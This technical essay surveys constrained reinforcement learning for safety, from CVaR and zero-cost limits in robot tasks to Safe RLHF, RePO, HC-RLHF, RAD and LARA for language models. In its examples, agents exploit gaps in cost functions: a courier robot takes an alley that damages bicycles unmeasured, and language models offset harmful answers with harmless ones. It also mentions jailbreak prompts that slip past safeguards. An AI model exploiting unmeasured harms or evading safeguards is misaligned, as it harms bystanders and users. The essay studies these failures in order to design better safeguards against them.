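A limit of 25 on CVaR with α = 0.05 therefore keeps the average cost at or below 25 under any shift that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely. The courier's best policy under this limit scrapes a kerb on 2.5% of trips, which cost 30 each, while the others cost 20. If scrapes became 20 times as likely, half of all trips would end in one and the average cost would be 25. The guarantee does not cover the CVaR itself, which rises to 30 once the scrape rate doubles.

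"Outcome" here means a whole episode, and small changes at each step can add up to a large change over an episode. For the robot that cuts through a hazard with probability 0.025 at each of 1,000 steps, doubling that probability to 0.05 makes an episode with 50 unsafe steps about 20,000 times as likely. It also raises the average cost to 50, above the original CVaR of about 36 for α = 0.05. To allow for such shifts, the adversary must be able to change the probabilities at every step. If it can raise each step's probabilities by a factor of up to 20, the chance of an unsafe step can reach 0.5 and the average cost 500. The nested CVaR for this robot was also 500, because a nested CVaR is the worst case over a rectangular set.

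A CVaR limit gives no protection against outcomes that have zero probability in the model, since multiplying that probability by 20 still gives zero. If ice, which the model leaves out, caused accidents costing 1,000 on 1% of the courier's trips, whichever route the courier took, the average cost would rise from 20.25 to about 30. A KL ball doesn't protect against such outcomes either. Contamination sets do allow for them, but only if the designer can represent them as states of the model and knows how much the worst of them could cost.

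### When the cost function is wrong

So far, only the probabilities have been uncertain, and the cost function has been correct. Suppose the courier gets a fifth route, through an alley, with a reward of 9 and a measured cost of zero. On every trip, the robot does 100 units of damage to parked bicycles, which the cost function doesn't count.

With a limit of 25 on expected cost, the courier still takes the shortcut every time, because it earns 10. If the designer lowers the limit to 5 for safety, the best policy takes the alley on 80% of trips. The measured average cost falls from 25 to 5, but the true average rises from 25 to 85. With a CVaR limit of 25 and α = 0.05, the courier takes the alley on 95% of trips. Stricter limits make the alley more attractive here because its harm is not measured and so uses none of the allowance. An uncertainty set for the transition probabilities doesn't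 help, since the alley's measured cost is zero under every transition model in the set.

If the designer can give a range for an uncertain cost, they can simply use the top of the range. Varagapriya notes that earlier work solved this version of the problem with linear programming. This approach doesn't cover harms that nobody thought of, because the designer can't give a range for them.

Such gaps are behind the criticism, which Ray and colleagues address, that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. They say that much research on aligning AI with human intentions tries to avoid handwritten safety rules and derives objectives from human judgments instead, because the people who write the rules may forget to penalise some unsafe behaviour or may accidentally encourage harm.

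They reply that people can teach cost functions this way too, and that the result should transfer between tasks. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn. They reason that a learning algorithm usually needs less data when it can use what people already know about a problem's structure, which leaves fewer possibilities to search.

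They offer no experiment to support these conjectures, and the reply doesn't solve the bicycle problem, because people who judge the robot's behaviour from recordings can miss the same damage that a programmer forgot. Transferring a cost function that ignores bicycles to many robots also gives them all the same gap, although the designer then needs to correct it only once.

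## Why not forbid violations altogether?

Suppose the courier's cost function is complete, with no unmeasured damage in an alley, and the designer lowers the limit to zero. If costs are nonnegative, the three constraints are then equivalent. The average of C is zero only if C is zero with probability one. The CVaR lies between the average and the average divided by α, so it is zero exactly when the average is. Discounting no longer matters either, because a discounted sum of nonnegative costs is zero only if every cost is zero.

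Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* for a limit of zero when any cost represents a catastrophe. They say that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that setting a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a parameter that developers tune.

### No policy, or an idle one

The courier can't meet a limit of zero, because even its steady route has a cost of 20. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the limits, but this assumption is often false when the limits are zero. A Safety Gym robot can usually meet a limit of zero by parking in a clear spot, but it earns no reward there.

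Training can end near an idle policy even if a better safe one exists. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the agent can stay in one room or enter a second, where one action earns a reward and the other incurs a cost. The best policy enters and takes the rewarding action. But while CPO's policy is over the cost limit, every update reduces cost as fast as possible, so no update makes entering more likely. If the agent initially enters half the time, its return never exceeds half of the optimum.

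Random actions are another problem, because many trained policies draw their actions from a normal distribution, which gives every range of actions some probability. If some range of actions could take the robot into a hazard, such a policy can't have a violation probability of exactly zero while it samples its actions.

### A multiplier without a ceiling

Suppose some policy has a return of R_s and a cost that is m below the limit, and let R* be the best return within the limit. If the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier satisfies

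λ ≤ (R* − R_s)/m

because at that λ the safe policy's score, R_s + λm, can't exceed R*. For the delivery robot with d = 25, the long route gives λ ≤ (7 − 4)/15 = 0.2, which is the slope of its frontier. With d = 10, no route costs less than the limit, so m is zero and the bound disappears. Every λ above 0.2 then leads to the long route. A limit of zero always has this problem, since no policy can cost less than nothing.

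Sometimes no finite multiplier λ is large enough to bring the average cost to zero. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with an average return of v and an average cost of v². For λ ≥ 0.5, the best speed is 1/(2λ). This speed is 0.1 at λ = 5 and 0.01 at λ = 50, but it never reaches zero, so λ keeps rising. With finitely many states and actions, some finite multiplier is enough if a zero-cost policy exists.

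Wagner and colleagues point out that when the limit is zero, the multiplier can only increase. Every accident during exploration raises it permanently, and eventually the reward hardly affects the policy.

### Agents trained with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, here 75%, of the largest cost reduction available, so that the rest of the update can improve the reward. They prove that with exact updates and finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to its lowest possible value and the return converges to the highest achievable at that cost.

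The paper compares this method with ten others on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of zero. The table shows some results for the simple robot on the harder goal task and for Hopper. An episode is clean if it has no cost.

| Method | Goal: return | Goal: average cost | Goal: clean episodes | Hopper: return | Hopper: clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
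| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 860 | 100% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 970 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 890 | 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% | 160 | 60% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9 | 86% | 880 | 100% |

On Hopper, three of these methods eliminated violations and still earned a good return. On the goal task, none came close to zero cost. SB-TRPO's average cost would have met the usual limit of 25, but about a third of its episodes had violations, and the average cost of those episodes was around 56.

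Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals. Each update used 20,000 steps, or about 20 full episodes of the goal task. If 1% of episodes had a violation, 82% of such batches would contain none and so would give the algorithm no information about how to avoid one. The zero limit still had some benefit, since raising it to 15 for the other methods made agents on the easier tasks less safe without increasing their reward much.

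### A positive limit for every run

A less extreme requirement is that every run stay within a positive limit d, so P(C ≤ d) = 1. This is a chance constraint with δ = 0, and a CVaR limit approaches it as α shrinks to zero. An expected-cost limit is still a different requirement. If every run must stay within d = 25, the courier must always take the steady route and earns a reward of 6, instead of the 6.25 it could earn under the CVaR limit.

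*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which going left earns 1 and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If no episode may exceed five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit of five applies instead to expected damage, a policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second exceeds five units of damage in about a third of its episodes.

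To find out which actions are allowed, Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest remaining budget that makes action a safe in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of { damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) }

The maximum covers every next state that can occur, however unlikely, so the courier needs a budget of 20 for the steady route, 30 for the kerb route and 1,000 for the shortcut, whether the shortcut's accidents happen once in 40 trips or once in a billion.

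A learner therefore only has to observe each possible transition at least once, not estimate its probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then (1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/ε) samples per state-action pair are enough to observe them all with probability 1 − ε. For 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.05, that is about 1,430 samples if μ = 0.01 and 14 million if μ is one in a million. The designer must know μ in advance, and the learner may still miss a transition, with probability up to ε. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise guarantees zero violations only with high probability, and only after an estimation phase in which the agent's policies may be unsafe. Test runs can't rule out violations either, because after n episodes without one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability is still about 3/n.

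McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment. Checking at every moment matters when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because a car that has run dry can't reach the next petrol station. They prove that randomising never helps under such a constraint. A small change in the limit can also make the best return jump. Raising the limit from 39 to 40 increases the delivery robot's best return from 4 to 10 if every trip must stay within it, but only from 9.8 to 10 if the limit applies to expected cost. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and with two budgets, so is finding any policy that respects both. Efficient algorithms exist if the designer lets the total slightly exceed the budget and the largest cost meets a certain condition.

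### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns the problem of keeping every run within a budget into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. The policy observes how much of the budget remains, and once the budget is negative, the agent receives a penalty of n at every step instead of its normal reward. If n is infinite, any policy that might exceed the budget has an infinitely bad score. So if the best policy's score is finite, that policy never exceeds the budget and has the highest return of all policies that don't. If every policy might exceed the budget, they all score equally badly and the method can't choose between them.

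In software, the penalty n must be finite. Sootla and colleagues prove that as n grows, the best achievable score approaches its value for an infinite penalty, provided that rewards are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and transitions vary continuously with the state and action. But any finite n still permits violations that are rare enough. If the courier receives a penalty of n once per overspent trip, it prefers the shortcut to the steady route whenever 0.025n is less than 4, so n must be above 160 to make it choose the steady route. If accidents happened once in a million trips, n would have to be above four million. A finite n therefore works like a hand-set multiplier on the probability of violation. After overspending, the agent can't gain reward by doing more harm, but it also has no reason to limit the harm.

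Very large penalties also cause numerical problems. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but violations increased again at 10,000 and 100,000. On a simpler pendulum, no test episode exceeded the budget, though Sootla and colleagues ran only 100 episodes per policy. In Safety Gym, a few episodes exceeded it. On navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming's agents whose observations included their budget also failed to control the tail of the cost distribution.

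The designer can also change the limit after training. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with starting budgets drawn from between 5 and 100, and these policies kept to limits of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only for 60.

### Does a safe continuation exist?

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that limiting the total cost of every run is equivalent to requiring that no step cost more than the remaining budget. Other requirements apply directly to each step, such as a maximum torque for a motor or an altitude range for a drone. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a state-wise constraint as h(x) ≤ 0 for every state x that the agent visits.

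Avoiding violations requires checking more than the present state, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall it can't steer around, it will crash. Reachability methods therefore distinguish the safe set, where no violation is happening, from the feasible set, where the agent can still avoid violations from then on.

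Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce RESPO, which learns the probability φ(s) that a violation occurs now or later. It is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals the average of φ over the next states. In a deterministic world, φ under the safest policy is either 0 or 1, and the objective has two parts:

- Where φ is 0, the agent maximises reward and must never incur a cost.
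- Where φ is 1, the agent minimises the total discounted cost. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, it also returns to the feasible set whenever it can.

Unlike a chance constraint or Sauté RL, the second part gives the agent a reason to limit harm after a violation. An earlier method, RCRL, minimises only the largest future violation, so it can allow any number of smaller ones.

In a stochastic environment, φ, the probability of a violation under the safest policy, may be above zero everywhere. RESPO then weights reward by 1 − φ and cost by φ, so it again accepts some risk. It also defines the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected cost. If one action always costs 1 and another costs 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, RESPO treats the first as safer and φ is 1, although the second avoids any violation 90% of the time. The learned estimate of φ is also discounted,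 so with a factor of 0.99, a certain violation 100 steps away counts as a probability of only 0.37.

Ganai and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for finite problems, assuming that a zero-cost policy exists wherever φ is 0. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the multiplier is finite in practice, which limits how far the result holds. In the experiments, RESPO had no violations on HalfCheetah and low but positive costs on some other tasks. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but almost no reward.

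### Checking a policy after training

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* tests the finished policy instead. For each state in a set of recorded runs, the test has three steps:

1. A program called POLAR calculates bounds on the speed and turning rate that the network can output if each of its inputs is wrong by up to 0.01.
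2. The test combines the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which gives nine actions.
3. A simple model of a two-wheeled robot follows each action for one control interval. The state passes if the robot always stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle.

Only the first step is a proof. The study describes the collision check as a sampled test, not a formal proof that the moving robot is safe. "Reachable" means something narrower here than in RESPO because the test covers one control interval rather than the whole future.

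In simulation, 99.1% of states passed. RCPO had a lower average cost, but only 97.4% of its states passed, so the test measures something that average cost does not. Yet in runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of states passed. Collisions rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8% in 500 trials on a real robot, while the share of states that passed barely changed, at 99.2%. The study attributes the drop in performance to difficulties such as sensor noise and actuation delays, but the robot model in the test has no delays. The test also holds the policy's remaining budget at its starting value, although the budget changes during a run. It takes 2.5 seconds per state and works only for small networks.

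### Forbidding harm or pricing it

One advantage of a limit on every run is that it still holds if the designer's probabilities are wrong or later change, as long as the list of possible outcomes is complete. If accidents and scrapes become twice as likely, a courier that must stay within 25 on every trip is unaffected, because its steady route still costs 20.

Hard limits remove the residual tail only for harms that both the model and the cost function include. If the list leaves out ice, or the cost function leaves out damage to bicycles in the alley, the guarantee doesn't cover them. In the second case, a limit of zero would even force the courier to take the alley on every trip, because no other route has a measured cost of zero.

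Soft limits permit some harm, but they specify how much, and the multiplier shows how much reward would be lost under a stricter limit. A soft limit can also allow an accident rate of one in a billion while ruling out one in 40, whereas a hard limit rules out both. This weakens Wagner and colleagues' argument that no level of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Even aviation rules allow a very low rate of catastrophic failures, because requiring zero would ground every aircraft.

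Designers can use both kinds of limit in one system. In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a program that plans medical treatment must never exceed a maximum dose and must also keep the probability that the patient dies below a set limit. The program chooses the dose, so it can always obey the first limit, but no treatment plan can guarantee that a seriously ill patient survives.

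## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned under a limit on expected harm?

A hard limit would forbid a language model from giving any harmful response, whatever the prompt. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts with that requirement but relaxes it to a limit on average harm, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. In the resulting CMDP, the prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete response is an episode. The episode's cost C is the score that a second neural network, the cost model, gives the finished response.

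The method modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train a model on people's judgements. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. Each preference can reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes conflict. For example, a thorough answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

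### Safe RLHF, step by step

1. Crowdworkers mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns a score R from the helpfulness rankings. It predicts that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
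3. A cost model learns C from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful responses. It also learns from the safety labels, which push C above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones.
4. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm changes it to increase R − λC on average. A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
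5. The algorithm updates the multiplier from a moving average J_C of the cost:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + αλ_k(J_C − d)

Here α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero. (Dai and colleagues write the limit as −d, so their d has the opposite sign.)

The crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

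Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, in three rounds with limits on expected harm of 0, −3 and −3. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with each of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well in GPT-4's comparisons.

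These are research models, and none of the later papers below reports using its constraint in a commercial product. The nearest commercial example they cite is Meta's Llama 2. According to Dai and colleagues, its method requires developers to set the weights on reward and cost by hand.

### When harmless answers pay for harmful ones

If costs can be negative, harmless responses can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, if 90% of responses score −5 and the harmful 10% score +40, the average is −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. Markov's inequality can't be used to bound the share of harmful responses here, because it requires nonnegative costs.

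A weaker bound survives if the cost model never gives a score below some floor −m. Adding m to every score makes them all nonnegative, so for any x above d,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ (d + m)/(x + m)

With d = 0 and a floor of −5, at most 11% of responses can score 40 or more, but with a floor of −20, up to 33% can. The limit permits more harm when the cost model can give harmless responses lower scores.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers, each scoring +40, to 20% of prompts and scores −5 on the rest. Its average cost is 4, so it fails. If the developer adds an equal number of cooking questions, on which the model also scores −5, the average falls to −0.5 and the model passes, even though its responses have not changed. If the share of prompts that draw harmful answers then rises from 10% to 12% after release, the average becomes 0.4 and the model exceeds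 the limit.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already within the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training it further under the average limit didn't make it safer.

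### Limiting the cost of each response

Peng and colleagues' alternative, RePO, requires C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. It replaces C in the penalty with max(C, 0), so a harmless response contributes zero however harmless it is. Lowering a score from −5 to −10 reduces Safe RLHF's penalty as much as lowering one from 5 to 0, whereas only the second change reduces RePO's penalty.

In each batch, the algorithm treats responses with a cost C above zero as unsafe and the rest as safe. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a combination of helpfulness and lower cost. The multiplier rises with the average of max(C, 0) and never falls, because the limit is zero and this average cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the multiplier, which means the trained model can still break the limit.

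The table compares the methods on two starting models. The cost model scored the responses in the middle columns, while GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Share with C ≤ 0 | Share safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
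| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF brought the Llama model's average cost well below zero, but 23% of its responses still scored as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 9% and slightly raised the average reward, which Safe RLHF had lowered. However, RePO doesn't guarantee that any particular response is safe, and for both methods GPT-4 rated far more responses as unsafe than the cost model did.

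### Testing the average before release

Safe RLHF aims for an average within the limit but doesn't check whether the finished model achieves it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The finished model then answers the m prompts that it hasn't seen, and passes only if

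average cost + t × s/√m ≤ d

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

The probability that the algorithm returns a model with a true average above d is at most δ. This bound requires the sample average to be approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test unless a few extreme scores dominate. It also requires that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

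In 30 trials with δ = 0.1 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the algorithm never returned a model over the limit. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the allowed 10%. But the training sets were resamples of the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. In another experiment, where each result comes from a single run, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

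A model can still earn the certificate while giving some very harmful responses. The model that scores −5 on 90% of responses and +40 on the rest has a standard deviation of 13.5, so with δ = 0.1 it would typically pass a test with more than about 1,200 prompts. More test data would only make the developer more confident in the average. The pessimistic training limit discourages such a wide spread of costs, but the final test certifies only the mean.

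### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) changes both the cost score and the penalty. Its cost model is a classifier, trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, that scores responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Since no score is negative, Markov's inequality applies again. If the average score is at most 0.1, at most 20% of responses can score 0.5 or more.

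One of their arguments for the new model is that rankings can outweigh safety labels, because K responses to a prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K labels. In their example, people always rank one safe response as more harmful than an even safer one, which scores −0.9. Once K reaches about 5, the first response gets a positive score, which wrongly marks it as unsafe. But Dai and colleagues' training formula includes both responses' safety labels with every comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With equal numbers of each, the first response scores −0.45 and is still marked as safe.

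The comparison with human judgements is also hard to interpret. Of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, Pandit and colleagues' cost model marked 786 as safe, and people agreed about 714 of them. The original cost model marked only 94 as safe. But Peng and colleagues found that an original Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups applied or interpreted the scores differently.

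Instead of adjusting a multiplier, Pandit and colleagues maximise

J_R − λ max(J_C − d, 0)

with a fixed λ. The penalty disappears when the average cost is within the limit. They prove that the best policy for this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. (The proof assumes that the reward is never negative. If it can be as low as −R_max, λ must be twice as large.)

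The theorem bounds only expected harm, and only for the optimal policy, which training may not find. The bound is also loose for moderate penalties. With rewards up to 10 and λ = 30, expected harm can exceed the limit by up to 0.33 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In practice, λ = 30 brought all the test responses into the safe region, but many became much less helpful.

On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, the new method gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. The cost model used to train the new method also classified the responses, so this comparison favours that method. Human raters saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, the new method won 59% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win.

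### Comparing whole distributions

A limit can also compare the model's entire cost distribution with that of a reference model. It can require the reference's distribution to have first-order stochastic dominance over the new model's, which means that each quantile of the new model's cost is no higher than the same quantile of the reference's. The new model's median cost is then no higher than the reference's, and its worst 5% of responses cost no more than the reference's worst 5%. Very harmless answers can't offset very harmful ones, because each quantile is compared separately. However, the requirement is relative, so a poor reference model allows a lot of harm.

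Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use this idea in a method called RAD. The constraint that they actually train with is weaker than dominance:

∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ

Q(u) is the cost below which a share u of responses falls, and κ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the quantiles that improved and ignores those that got worse.

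Suppose the reference model has a cost of 0 on 90% of responses and 20 on the rest, while the new model has a cost of −12 on 90% and 200 on the rest. The improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10, the value used in the paper. Yet the cost of the worst tenth rises from 20 to 200, and the average cost from 2 to 9.2. A requirement that the average fall by 10 would reject the new model.

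Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse, in which case the average falls by at least κ. They say the worsened part typically approaches zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

Weighting the quantiles makes the method more useful. If only the worst tenth counts, as in CVaR, the new model in the example shows no improvement and fails. Chittepu and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with several weightings, using three seeds for each. The cost model classified 97% of responses as safe with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights and 93% with Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, and its responses tended to be less helpful.

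On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%. This difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst responses did better, and was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%.

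### Choosing among several answers

All of these methods retrain the language model. A developer can instead leave it unchanged, generate several answers to each prompt and choose one by its reward and cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this with a method called LARA, which picks the answer with the highest R − λC. The multiplier comes from a calibration before release:

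1. The model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the algorithm weights each response by exp((R − λC)/β) and computes the weighted average cost. The constant β controls how far the choice may depart from the model's usual responses.
3. If this average is above the limit, the algorithm tries a higher λ, and otherwise a lower one. The average can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds the right value.
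4. The algorithm repeats the calculation on resampled prompts and keeps a value near the top of the resulting range as a safety margin.

With Llama 3.2 3B and a choice among 20 answers, the average cost stayed within every limit that the method could reach.

| Limit | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
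| −5.00 | None found | – |

Lowering the average harm score becomes much harder near −4.5 because the unchanged model rarely writes anything that scores much lower. A developer who wants a lower average has to retrain the model.

LARA also controls a mean across prompts, so the loophole remains. Chittepu and colleagues treat the link between λ and the average cost as exact when the system chooses among complete answers, but their theorem describes a model that draws answers at random with the weights in step 2. They call λ a heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token. In their tests, choosing among 20 complete answers worked best of the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best overall.

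Pandit and colleagues give a guarantee for each individual response. Their version subtracts λ max(C − d, 0) from the reward of each candidate. If at least one candidate has a cost of at most d and λ is at least R_max/ε, the chosen answer has a cost of at most d + ε, again assuming nonnegative rewards. This bound doesn't depend on answers to other prompts, so low costs there cannot offset a high cost here.

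The guarantee depends on the model producing an acceptable candidate. If each of ten candidates independently has a 60% chance of being acceptable, all ten will be unacceptable for only about one in 10,000 prompts. If a jailbreak lowers that chance to 5%, all ten will be unacceptable about 60% of the time. The system will still choose one of them unless the developer adds a rule to refuse.

### What a cost of 5 means

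Each of these guarantees applies to the cost model's scores rather than to harm itself. Safe RLHF trains the cost model on safety labels so that σ(C) estimates the probability that a crowdworker would call a response with score C harmful. A score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%, and a score of 6 to 99.8%. The rankings add some information about which responses are worse, but they too reflect how reliably people prefer one response to another. A crude insult and working instructions for a nerve agent could both score 6 if people object to both equally reliably. The upper tail of the distribution of scores therefore contains the most obviously harmful responses, which need not be the most damaging.

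HC-RLHF and LARA train their cost models only on rankings from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset that judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Rankings determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted rankings unchanged, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful. The LARA experiments therefore set different limits for two small models, −4 for Llama and +0.8 for Qwen, because their average costs differed before fine-tuning. RAD is less sensitive to this problem because adding a constant to every score shifts the new model's distribution and the reference's by the same amount.

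Even a cost model with a meaningful zero makes mistakes. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or harmful. Scoring more held-out responses gives a more precise estimate of the average score, but it can't reveal harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless. To find those, developers need people or an independent model to judge a sample of the responses that the cost model scored as harmless.
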